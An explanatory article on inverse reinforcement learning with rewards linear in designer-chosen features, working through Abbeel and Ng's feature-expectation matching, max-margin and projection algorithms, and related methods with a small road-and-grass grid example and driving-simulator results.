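# Linear reward functions over designer-chosen features in inverse reinforcement learning

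## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what is a reward linear in features?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses an agent's recorded behaviour to infer what the agent was trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. The observed agent, which may be a human driver or a computer program, is called the expert, and one recorded run of its behaviour is called a demonstration.

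Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because people often find a task easier to do than to score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could specify exactly how to weigh these factors against each other. In their experience, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the machine behaved acceptably.

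Inverse reinforcement learning is also called inverse optimal control. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces "inverse optimal control" to Kalman in 1964 and "inverse reinforcement learning" to Russell in 1998. It distinguishes both from behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring their purpose. Ng and Russell (2000) then presented three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For about a decade after that, the main methods assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of quantities a designer had specified beforehand, so only the weights had to be learned.

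### The forward problem

The standard setting for inverse reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. The running example is a robot that has to cross a field of square cells, some road and some grass.

The *state* s is the agent's situation, here the cell the robot occupies. An *action* a is a choice available to the agent, here a move to a neighbouring cell. The *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The robot always goes where it steers, so its probabilities are all 0 or 1, but the model also allows actions to fail. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, each action had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

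The *reward function* r(s) assigns a number to each state. (Some versions score the state and action together, which Abbeel and Ng say adds no difficulty.) The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each action in each state. The *value* of a policy is the discounted total reward it collects on average:

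V(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

where E averages over everything random: the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own choices. An optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach. A *planner* is any algorithm that takes a reward function and returns the best policy or path, such as value iteration or the route-finding algorithm A*. People who work on route planning usually talk about cost, which is just the reward with its sign flipped, and their planners look for the cheapest path.

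The robot has three routes across the field. Route A crosses 6 road cells. Route B crosses 3 road cells and 2 grass cells. Route C crosses 4 grass cells. The routes share only a start and a goal, which earn no reward. Because each action has a fixed outcome, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a route (or choosing one at random). Every route ends, so we can leave out discounting by setting γ = 1.

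### The inverse problem has too many answers

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is given the states, actions, transition probabilities, and either the expert's full policy or a few demonstrations, but not the reward function. It must find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

A reward of zero in every state is always a solution to the inverse reinforcement learning problem, but a useless one, because every policy then has value zero and the expert's behaviour is no better than any other. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) cites this all-zero reward as the clearest sign that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single solution.

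Excluding the zero reward does not remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose the expert takes route A. A reward of −1 for each road cell and −2 for each grass cell gives A a total of −6, B −7 and C −8, so A is best. A reward of −1 for road and −100 for grass also makes A best. So does +1 for road and 0 for grass, which rewards being on roads and doesn't penalize grass. The demonstration fits all three rewards, though they describe quite different goals.

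Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name two changes to a reward that never alter which policy is optimal. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The other is potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where h is any function over states. Along a trajectory, each step subtracts what the previous step added for arriving at a cell. Every route on the field therefore gets the same total bonus, h(goal) − h(start), and the ranking of the routes doesn't change.

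Other differences do matter, and Gleave and Toyer point out that they may only show up in states the expert never visited. Two rewards that both fit the first field perfectly can lead the robot to act differently in a second field, where it must choose between 10 road cells and 4 grass cells. With weights of −1 for road and −2 for grass, the totals are −10 and −8, so it drives over the grass. With weights of −1 and −100, the totals are −10 and −400, so it stays on the road.

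More data from the first field would not have settled this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward stays unidentifiable even given perfect information about optimal behaviour. Watching the same expert in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, does help, at least if the expert randomises somewhat between actions. The second field is a crude example of a different environment. Seeing the expert take the 10-cell road there would have ruled out the weights of −1 and −2.

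Recent work calls all the rewards that fit the expert the *feasible set*. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), this set contains more than one reward under each of the three usual models of an expert: one who acts optimally, one who also gets a bonus for randomness, and one who picks better actions more often. An algorithm that returns a single reward therefore needs another rule for choosing one from the set. Ng and Russell, for instance, preferred rewards under which the expert's policy outperformed the alternatives by as much as possible. Much of the difference between the methods of the 2000s is in this rule.

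### Features and weights

One way to handle this ambiguity is to pick a reward from the feasible set. Another is to assume that the reward is linear in the features, which shrinks the set of candidate rewards before looking at any behaviour.

A *feature map* φ is a function, fixed in advance by a designer, that turns a state into a list of k numbers. The *weights* w are another list of k numbers, and the learner estimates these. The reward is their product, term by term:

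r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The field example has two features, so k = 2. The first is 1 on a road cell and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 on a grass cell and 0 elsewhere. So φ(road) = (1, 0), φ(grass) = (0, 1), and the weights w = (−1, −2) reproduce the first reward from the previous section. The designer chooses the terrain features, and the learner infers their weights.

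Shah and colleagues use nearly the same set-up in their experiments. Their grid has four kinds of terrain (grass, rock, water and plain ground) with one feature for each, and exactly one feature is on in each cell. Two simulated experts walk from the same start to the same goal, but one prefers grass and the other rock. Both experts share the features φ, which describe the world, and differ only in the weights w, which represent their preferences.

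The word "linear" causes some confusion here. The reward is linear in the *weights*, and nothing requires it to be linear in the raw state. Consider a car whose raw state consists of its position and speed and the position of a nearby pedestrian. A designer could supply these features:

- the distance to the pedestrian, which already takes a square root to compute;
- a threshold, equal to 1 if that distance is under two metres and 0 otherwise;
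- the car's speed multiplied by the threshold, so that speed only matters when the pedestrian is close.

A weighted sum of these features jumps at two metres and treats speed differently on either side, so it is not linear in position. It still counts as a linear reward because each weight multiplies a number that the designer's code has already computed. The learner can estimate how bad it is to be within two metres of someone, but it can't change the threshold to three. If it had to estimate the threshold too, the reward would no longer be linear in the quantities being estimated.

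A reward linear in features can represent any reward function over a finite set of states if every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The reward r(s) is then the weight on the feature for s, so the weights can be chosen to give each state any reward. The linear form becomes restrictive when the designer uses only a few features.

Abbeel and Ng's experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states, so one feature per state would have required 16,384 weights. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells and used one feature per block, which required only 64 weights. This forces all 256 cells in a block to have the same reward. The restriction did no harm in their experiment because they had built the true reward from the same blocks. Outside a simulation, nobody can guarantee such a match, and if no weighted sum of the features can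 express the true reward, the features are misspecified.

### The value of a policy is w·μ(π)

Linear rewards have one algebraic property on which almost everything in the early methods rests. Put r(s) = w·φ(s) into the definition of value. The weights are constants, so they come out of the average:

V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) ] = w·E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. It has k entries regardless of the number of states, and it doesn't depend on the weights. Given μ(π), a learner can compute the value of π under any weights with k multiplications. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every linear reward over those features, even if they behave differently.

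Feature expectations summarize a policy's *visitation frequencies*, which are how often it is expected to visit each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Summing over actions gives the frequency for each state. For any reward function, linear or not, the value of a policy is the sum over states of visitation frequency times reward. The feature expectations μ(π) are the same sum with each state's feature vector in place of its reward. When each state has its own feature, the feature expectations are the state visitation frequencies. With few features, many different sets of visitation frequencies give the same μ.

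On the field, with no discounting and no accidents, a route's feature expectations are its counts of road and grass cells. The table gives these counts for the three routes, road first, and the routes' values under three choices of weights.

| Route | μ (road, grass) | w = (−1, −2) | w = (−1, −1) | w = (−2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | −6 | −6 | −12 |
| B | (3, 2) | −7 | −5 | −12 |
| C | (0, 4) | −8 | −4 | −12 |

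If the penalty for grass is more than one and a half times the penalty for road, A is the best route. If it is less than that, C is best. B comes second in both cases, and no linear reward over these two features makes it strictly best. The feature expectations of B, (3, 2), are the average of those of A, (6, 0), and C, (0, 4). B's value under any weights is therefore the average of the other two values, and an average can't be larger than both of the numbers being averaged. At best, B ties with both other routes, which happens when w is a multiple of (2, 3).

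Abbeel and Ng consider policies that toss a coin once, at the start, to choose which of two other policies to follow. The feature expectations of such a mixture are the weighted average of the two policies' feature expectations. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C therefore has feature expectations (3, 2), the same as a robot that takes B every day. Any reward linear in the road and grass features gives both robots the same expected total.

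Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex function of the terrain doesn't help either. Each cell is either road or grass, so a reward that depends only on terrain has just two values, and the two weights already set those. To make B strictly best, the reward has to distinguish B's cells from other cells of the same terrain. One feature per cell would allow this, with 15 weights instead of 2. If B's cells have a reward of 0 and all the others −1, B scores 0, A scores −6 and C scores −4. A single well-chosen extra feature would also be enough. If one of B's cells is in the shade and the designer included shade as a feature, the feature expectations become (6, 0, 0) for A, (3, 2, 1) for B and (0, 4, 0) for C. Weights of (−2, −3, 1) then give B −11 and both A and C −12.

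## Why did the early methods assume a linear reward?

It is not strange for a robot to always take route B, but no linear reward over road and grass makes B strictly best. The researchers who built the early methods knew that the linear form was restrictive, and their papers give several reasons for adopting it anyway.

### Fewer numbers to learn

Ng and Russell started without the linear assumption. The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats the reward as a table, with one unknown number for each state. The learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy.

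Suppose the expert takes action a* in state s. The reward r(s) is the same whichever action the expert takes there, so a* is optimal if it leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any alternative action a would:

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)  for every state s and action a

Both sums run over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of starting in s′ and following the expert's policy. That value is a sum of rewards weighted by visitation frequencies, which the learner can compute from the policy and the transition probabilities. Every inequality is therefore linear in the unknown rewards, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them.

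To pick one reward from this set, Ng and Russell looked for the one that best separates the expert from the alternatives. In each state the program measures the gap between the expert's action and, as Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, the next best action. It then maximizes

(sum of the gaps over all states) − λ Σ |r(s)|

while keeping every reward between −R_max and R_max. Without that bound, multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply the gaps by ten, and (for a small λ) there would be no maximum. This is a linear program, a type of optimization with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. The term with λ is an L1 penalty, meaning that it charges for the absolute size of each reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that it encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and that the solution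 gets simpler as λ grows.

The field is small enough to solve by hand. The robot has a choice only at the start, so there is just one gap to measure. Let the expert take route A and set R_max = 1. Raising a reward on A by one unit widens the gap by one and costs λ. Lowering rewards elsewhere only helps if B and C both get worse, so each unit of gap gained that way costs 2λ. That produces these solutions:

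| λ | Total reward on A | Total on B | Total on C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | −4 | −4 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate penalty gives a simple reward of +1 on each cell of A and 0 elsewhere, but a large one gives the all-zero reward that the program was meant to avoid.

The table approach needs 15 unknowns for this tiny field, and it breaks down completely when there are infinitely many states. Ng and Russell's second algorithm handles this by assuming that r(s) = w·φ(s). The value of a state then splits into k pieces:

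V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + … + w_kV_k(s)

where V₁ is the value the expert's policy would have if the first feature were the reward, and so on. The learner can compute all the pieces in advance, so the inequalities are now linear in k weights, however many states there are. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list the other changes for continuous states. The program checks the inequalities only at a sample of states, and it limits the size of the weights. It also allows violations at a price, since there may be no weights that make the expert optimal.

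A's reward on the field exceeds B's by 3w₁ − 2w₂ and C's by twice that. With weights between −1 and 1, the smaller gap is largest at w = (1, −1), where it equals 5. The program has learned two weights for terrain instead of 15 numbers for individual cells.

Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, describe another advantage of linear rewards, which Abbeel and Ng used. A learner whose feature totals equal the expert's earns the same reward under any weights, so it can try to match those totals without first determining which of the many possible rewards is the true one.

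### New states and new maps

The 15-number table gives no rewards for a second field, because none of its cells appear there. On that field, the two weights still assign a reward to every road and grass cell.

Abbeel and Ng wanted this kind of transfer. They wrote that reinforcement learning rests on the idea that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They contrasted their approach with that of Atkeson and Schaal (1997), who used a quadratic penalty to keep a robot arm close to a demonstrated trajectory. That works if the task is to reproduce the trajectory, but it doesn't suit highway driving, where the traffic is different every time.

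Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, trained on several maps at once, with different starts and goals, so that the learner could extrapolate to new maps. In one experiment they sorted a satellite image into five colour classes and added smoothed copies, so that each cell's features also reflected its surroundings. They supplied one example path that followed a road, learned the weights, and ran the A* planner on a separate region, where it also followed the roads. Then, using the same features, they supplied an example path that kept out of sight, and the new weights produced a path hidden among the trees. This is a nice demonstration, but the evidence consists of pictures of a single region for each behaviour.

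However, the transfer comes from the features, and a weighted sum is only one way of using them. A decision tree that took road and grass as inputs would also assign a reward to every cell of a new field. So this is a reason to use features instead of a table of states, but not a reason to prefer linear rewards. Not all features transfer, either. Abbeel and Ng's 64 grid features recorded which block of the grid a cell was in, and weights on those blocks mean nothing on a different grid.

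The features also have to describe the terrain on the new map. Suppose the second field has a pond. Water is neither road nor grass, so φ(water) = (0, 0) and its reward is 0 under any weights. With w = (−1, −2), water has the highest reward of any terrain on the map.

### Robots already had the features

The linear form also suited the way roboticists built their machines. According to *Maximum Margin Planning*, they often split a mobile robot's software into a perception system and a planning system. The perception system works out properties of the terrain, such as the supporting surface, the obstacles on it, the average colour at each location and the density of laser returns. The planning system takes a map of costs and finds the lowest-cost path through it.

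Engineers usually wrote rules by hand to turn the perception system's output into costs. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich describe the job as "simultaneously tweaking a large set of knobs that map features to costs". *Learning to Search* calls the process "guess-and-check" and says that for a skilled practitioner it "borders on algorithmic". The robot already had φ and a planner, so it made sense to have an algorithm tune the mapping from φ to costs and leave everything else unchanged.

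Weights are also easy to constrain. A* needs every step to have a positive cost, because otherwise a path could keep lowering its total cost forever. The weights (1, −1) from the linear program break this rule because they reward the robot for each road cell, so on a field with a loop of road it would do best to drive in circles. When the features are never negative, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich can deal with this by restricting the sign of each weight and resetting to zero any weight that breaks the restriction.

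The early methods can also include an engineer's prior knowledge as a linear constraint on the reward weights. For example, an engineer might require the penalty for grass on the field to be at least twice the penalty for road. Route A then has a total penalty of 6, B at least 7 and C at least 8, so A is the best route before the robot has seen any demonstration.

### Naming what matters is easier than weighing it

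Abbeel and Ng's difficulty in writing a reward for highway driving is itself a reason to use a linear one. They say in a footnote that the true reward for driving might be "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but very hard to write as a function of the car's state. With a linear reward, the designer only has to list features, which are more concrete than that phrase, and the algorithm infers their weights from the demonstrations.

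Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator with 15 features. Five recorded the car's lane, counting the two off-road strips, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For the "nice" style, which avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the algorithm put a weight of −0.077 on collisions. For the "nasty" style, which hit as many cars as possible, the weight was +0.234. A reader can tell the two styles apart from these weights. Abbeel and Ng say the weights generally make intuitive sense, but warn that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights.

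A weighted sum assumes that people trade things off at a fixed rate. Under w = (−1, −2), a grass cell is as bad as two road cells, whether it is the first grass cell of the trip or the hundredth. Real trade-offs often depend on the situation. For instance, following distance matters more at high speed, so a designer would need another combined feature, like the one for speed near a pedestrian. Some of the difficulty of weighing things then moves into choosing the features.

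### Older roots in control theory and economics

Bellman and Kalaba studied inverse optimal control in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), a year before the Kalman paper that is usually treated as its starting point. They started from an optimal policy, worked back to the criterion functions that lead to it, and found methods for some simple cases. According to *Learning to Search*, Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with a single control input, and more general solutions followed, up to the work of Boyd and colleagues in 1994.

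These control problems have a quadratic cost. For a system with two state variables x₁ and x₂ and one control u, the cost at each moment is

q₁x₁² + q₂x₁x₂ + q₃x₂² + ρu²

The cost is quadratic in the state but linear in the unknown coefficients. Its negative is therefore a linear reward with features x₁², x₁x₂, x₂² and u². The quadratic form determines these features, so no designer had to choose them.

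Suppose a controller sets the speed of a single variable x directly, so that x changes at rate u, and minimizes the cost qx² + ρu² added up over all future time. The best rule is u = −√(q/ρ)·x. An observer who sees the rule u = −2x can conclude that q/ρ = 4, which fixes both coefficients up to a common scale. An observer who sees the robot choose route A learns only that grass has more than one and a half times the cost of road. The observer learns less from the robot because it has to pick one of three routes, while the controller can adjust u by tiny amounts.

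Researchers are still working on larger versions, which are harder. According to Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), earlier studies mainly recovered the state costs and took the control costs as given. Their paper, *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, reconstructs both, along with the final-state cost.

Economists had already made a similar assumption about utility. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) covers the conditional logit model, in which a person chooses among options such as a bus and a car, and the analyst describes each option by attributes such as price and travel time. The standard form assumes the person's utility is a weighted sum of these attributes plus a random term, and the analyst estimates the weights w from observed choices. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to exp(w·attributes). Maximum-entropy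 inverse reinforcement learning later used the same formula for routes, with each route's feature totals as its attributes.

It is hard to tell how much the early inverse reinforcement learning papers borrowed from economics. Abbeel and Ng mention it only in a footnote, where they give more space to the study of movement. They write that simple reward functions, usually constructed by hand by researchers, often suffice to explain complicated behaviour. One example is Hogan's 1984 principle that primates move their limbs in a way that minimizes jerk. This gives at least some support for trying simple rewards first.

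### What the authors conceded

Abbeel and Ng called the linear assumption "fairly unrestrictive" if the set of features is rich enough. In their extreme case, every state-action pair has its own feature, so a linear function can represent any reward.

This is true, but rich features remove the other advantages. One feature per cell would explain a robot that always takes route B, but it would bring back the 15-number table. The assumption is useful only when the features are few and include the right ones (shade, in route B's case), and the argument from richness doesn't help anyone find them. Abbeel and Ng seem to have been aware of this, since they said in the same closing discussion that it remained important to learn rewards that are nonlinear in the features, and to add automatic feature construction and selection.

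*Maximum Margin Planning* says in a footnote that its method extends to nonlinear costs through kernels, a standard device for fitting curved functions with linear methods, but omits the details for lack of space. Three years later, *Learning to Search* argued that more flexible cost functions would reduce the "engineering burden" that linear ones left on the designer. A survey by Arora and Doshi (2018) lists nonlinear rewards among the extensions to the traditional methods.

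How to find good features is still an open question. Baimukashev, Kyrki and Alcan (2024) write that inverse reinforcement learning still usually represents the reward as a linear combination of features, and that which features are good "is not known in general". For continuous states, they generate candidate features from polynomials of the state variables and select from them automatically. The simplest nonlinear polynomials such a pool can contain are squares and products, like those in the old quadratic cost.

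## How does matching feature expectations produce a policy as good as the expert's?

Suppose the designer has chosen the features, and the learner knows the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, but not the reward weights. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are close to μ_E, that policy does about as well as the expert, whatever the expert's weights are.

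### Why the true weights don't matter

Let π be the learner's policy, and suppose μ(π) lies within a distance ε of μ_E. A policy's value is w·μ, so the two policies differ in value by

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second inequality requires the weight vector to have length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng ensure this by assuming that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. Because the features lie between 0 and 1, this assumption also keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

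The derivation doesn't depend on the particular values of w, so the bound holds for every linear reward with bounded weights. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the bound compares the learner's performance with the expert's actual performance.

Suppose the expert on the field always takes route B, so μ_E = (3, 2), and the learner always takes route A, which gives (6, 0). The distance between these points is √13, or about 3.6. If the weights have length 1, the two robots' values can differ by at most this distance. Weights in the direction (−3, 2) produce exactly that difference. Weights in the direction (−1, −2) produce a difference of about 0.45, but the learner has to allow for the worst case because the weights are unknown.

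Roboticists still teach this argument. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a slightly stronger condition than Abbeel and Ng did. It requires the learner's feature expectations to be close to the expert's from every starting state, whereas Abbeel and Ng compare averages over a random starting state.

### The max-margin algorithm

A planner can't search for a policy with given feature expectations, only for the best policy under a given reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore approaches μ_E indirectly, by calling the planner repeatedly with different weights:

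1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Run the planner with the reward w·φ(s), compute the feature expectations of the policy it returns, add that policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Each policy is a point in k-dimensional space, and w is a direction in that space. Step 2 finds the flat boundary that best separates the expert's point from the points found so far. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem, so Abbeel and Ng could use existing software. Ng and Russell had also looked for rewards that separate the expert from the alternatives, using a linear program. The limit on the length of w makes that program quadratic.

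The margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest weighted average of the points found so far. In step 4, the planner returns the policy whose feature expectations lie furthest in the direction w. Adding this point extends the set of available averages towards μ_E.

When the algorithm stops, it has a list of policies. For any reward weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list is no more than ε worse than the expert, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways to handle this. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the algorithm can find the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations that is closest to μ_E, then pick one policy at random at the start of each trip, using the proportions in that average as probabilities. This mixture needs at most k + 1 of the policies.

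### The projection method on the field

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single point, μ̄, which starts as the feature expectations of the first policy. Each iteration sets the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, the vector from μ̄ to the expert's feature expectations, and the planner returns the best policy for those weights. The new μ̄ is the point closest to μ_E on the line from the old μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations.

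Suppose the algorithm starts with route A on the field, so μ̄ = (6, 0). The weights are (3, 2) − (6, 0) = (−3, 2), which penalize road and reward grass. Under these weights A scores −18, B scores −5 and C scores 8, so the planner returns C. The midpoint of the line from (6, 0) to C's point, (0, 4), is the expert's point, (3, 2), so the distance to the expert is now 0 and the algorithm stops after one planner call. The resulting robot tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C.

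This robot matches the expert's totals on average but never takes the expert's route. The weights (−3, 2) don't describe the expert's preferences either, since under them B scores 13 less than C.

This weakens the argument that rewards transfer to new situations, because the guarantee covers only the policy. On the second field, where the robot chooses between 10 road cells and 4 grass cells, with the weights (−3, 2) it would cross the grass regardless of what the expert would have done.

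Now suppose the designer includes the shade feature, which is 1 on one of B's cells. The expert's point becomes (3, 2, 1), and the algorithm needs one more iteration:

| Current μ̄ | Distance to expert | Weights | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 3.7 | (−3, 2, 1) | C |
| (3, 2, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | B |
| (3, 2, 1) | 0 | stop | |

After the first iteration, the robot has the right amounts of road and grass but no shade. The next weights reward shade alone, and the planner returns B. The closest point on the new line is B, so the mixture no longer includes A and C, and the robot takes B every time.

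### How many iterations it takes

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 says that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations, where O(…) leaves out constant factors.

The proof follows one iteration of the projection method. Let d be the distance from μ̄ to μ_E, and let M be the point of the policy that the planner returns. No policy scores higher than M in the direction w, so M lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does. In the triangle with corners μ̄, μ_E and M, the angle at μ_E is therefore at least 90°. If e is the distance from μ_E to M, basic trigonometry puts the line from μ̄ to M no further from the expert than

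d · e / √(e² + d²)

which is always less than d.

The improvement is small when M is far away, so the proof also needs an upper bound on e. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and all the points fit in a box with diagonal √k/(1−γ). (The printed lemma has the looser k/(1−γ), but the last step of the proof uses the square root.) While d is larger than ε, each iteration shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor, and counting the iterations needed to reach ε gives the theorem.

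The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, although each call to the planner takes longer on a larger problem. The bound is very conservative. With 15 features, γ = 0.99 and an ε of 10, which is a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the expression in the proof gives about 11,000 iterations, whereas Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 iterations.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, found that the projection method, with a slight modification, is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956. The task is to find the point closest to μ_E in the polytope containing the feature expectations of all policies and their mixtures. On the field, this polytope is the line segment from A to C. In general, it can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, a number exponential in the number of states, so listing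 them all and projecting onto the polytope directly is infeasible. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm only needs the best corner in a given direction, which a planner can find.

Known results for the Frank–Wolfe algorithm removed the logarithm from the bound in Theorem 1. Zahavy and colleagues then added "away steps", which take probability away from policies that entered the mixture early and did not help. These steps make the number of iterations grow with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The constants still depend on the problem, but the modified version also did better in their experiments.

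The learner has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations (Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 2 covers how many it needs), and the estimate may lie outside the polytope. The projection formula can then give a policy a probability below 0 or above 1. They correct this by having the algorithm clip the probability to the range [0, 1].

### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in the driving simulator with 15 lane and distance features. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because it couldn't brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The only data for each of the five styles was the two-minute drive of 1,200 samples. After 30 iterations, a person inspected the resulting policies and picked one.

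The table compares the percentages of driving time for the expert and the chosen policy. It leaves out driving off the road on the left, which almost never happened.

| Style | | Colliding | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | expert | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.3 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| | learned | 0.0 | 9.0 | 22.9 | 60.4 | 7.6 |
| Nasty | expert | 11.7 | 6.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
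| | learned | 13.3 | 10.5 | 32.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Right lane, nice | expert | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 70.6 | 29.1 |
| | learned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 25.5 |
| Right lane, nasty | expert | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 29.1 | 70.6 |
| | learned | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| Middle lane | expert | 6.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | learned | 5.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The "right lane, nice" driver kept to the right lane and left the road to avoid cars, while the "right lane, nasty" driver stayed off the road and returned to it to hit cars. The learned policies reproduce both patterns closely. The match is worst for the nasty style, where the learned policy spends 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the expert.

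Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm "qualitatively" mimicked every style, which seems fair. They had no true reward for scoring the policies, so the experiment doesn't test the bound on value. The result also depends on human inspection, since a person who knew the style chose the policy that resembled it.

The weights are less convincing than the behaviour. For the middle-lane style, the algorithm gave the right lane a weight of −0.51 and the left lane −0.28. The expert had avoided both lanes completely, so the demonstration gives no evidence that either was worse.

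### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that the bound limits how much better the learner can do than the expert, as well as how much worse. A learner that matches a bad expert's feature expectations will therefore do almost as badly as the expert.

Their remedy uses something the designer often knows, which is whether a feature is good or bad. They define the features so that more of each is better, and restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that add up to 1. They then treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a mixed policy ψ and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert:

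v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The learner can always match the expert's feature expectations, so v* is never negative. If v* is positive, the best policy earns at least v* more reward than the expert under any allowed weights.

On the field, suppose the expert takes route B, whose road cells come first, but steps back once from the first grass cell onto the road before going on. The expert then crosses 4 road cells and 3 grass cells in total. The designer knows that crossing either terrain lowers the reward, so the features become minus the number of road cells and minus the number of grass cells. Route B without the detour crosses one fewer cell of each kind, which raises the reward by exactly 1 under any allowed weights. A fair coin toss between A and C gives the same expected gain, and no policy guarantees a larger one, so v* = 1.

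The projection method instead starts from A, finds C, and moves to the point on the line between them that is closest to the expert's feature expectations, about (3.2, 1.8). The next weights are roughly (0.8, 1.2). Both terrains now have positive weights, so if the robot can step back as the expert did, the planner will favor paths with unnecessary steps.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round it runs the planner, compares the resulting policy with the expert on each feature, and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy does worse than the expert. After T rounds, it returns a mixture that gives all T policies the same probability. Its bound on the number of rounds grows with log k, while the projection method's grows with k log k. With 15 features and the earlier values (γ = 0.99, ε = 10), both bounds are about 11,000 rounds,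 because Syed and Schapire's has larger constants. With 1,000 features, their bound is about 28,000 rounds and the projection method's is about 1.2 million.

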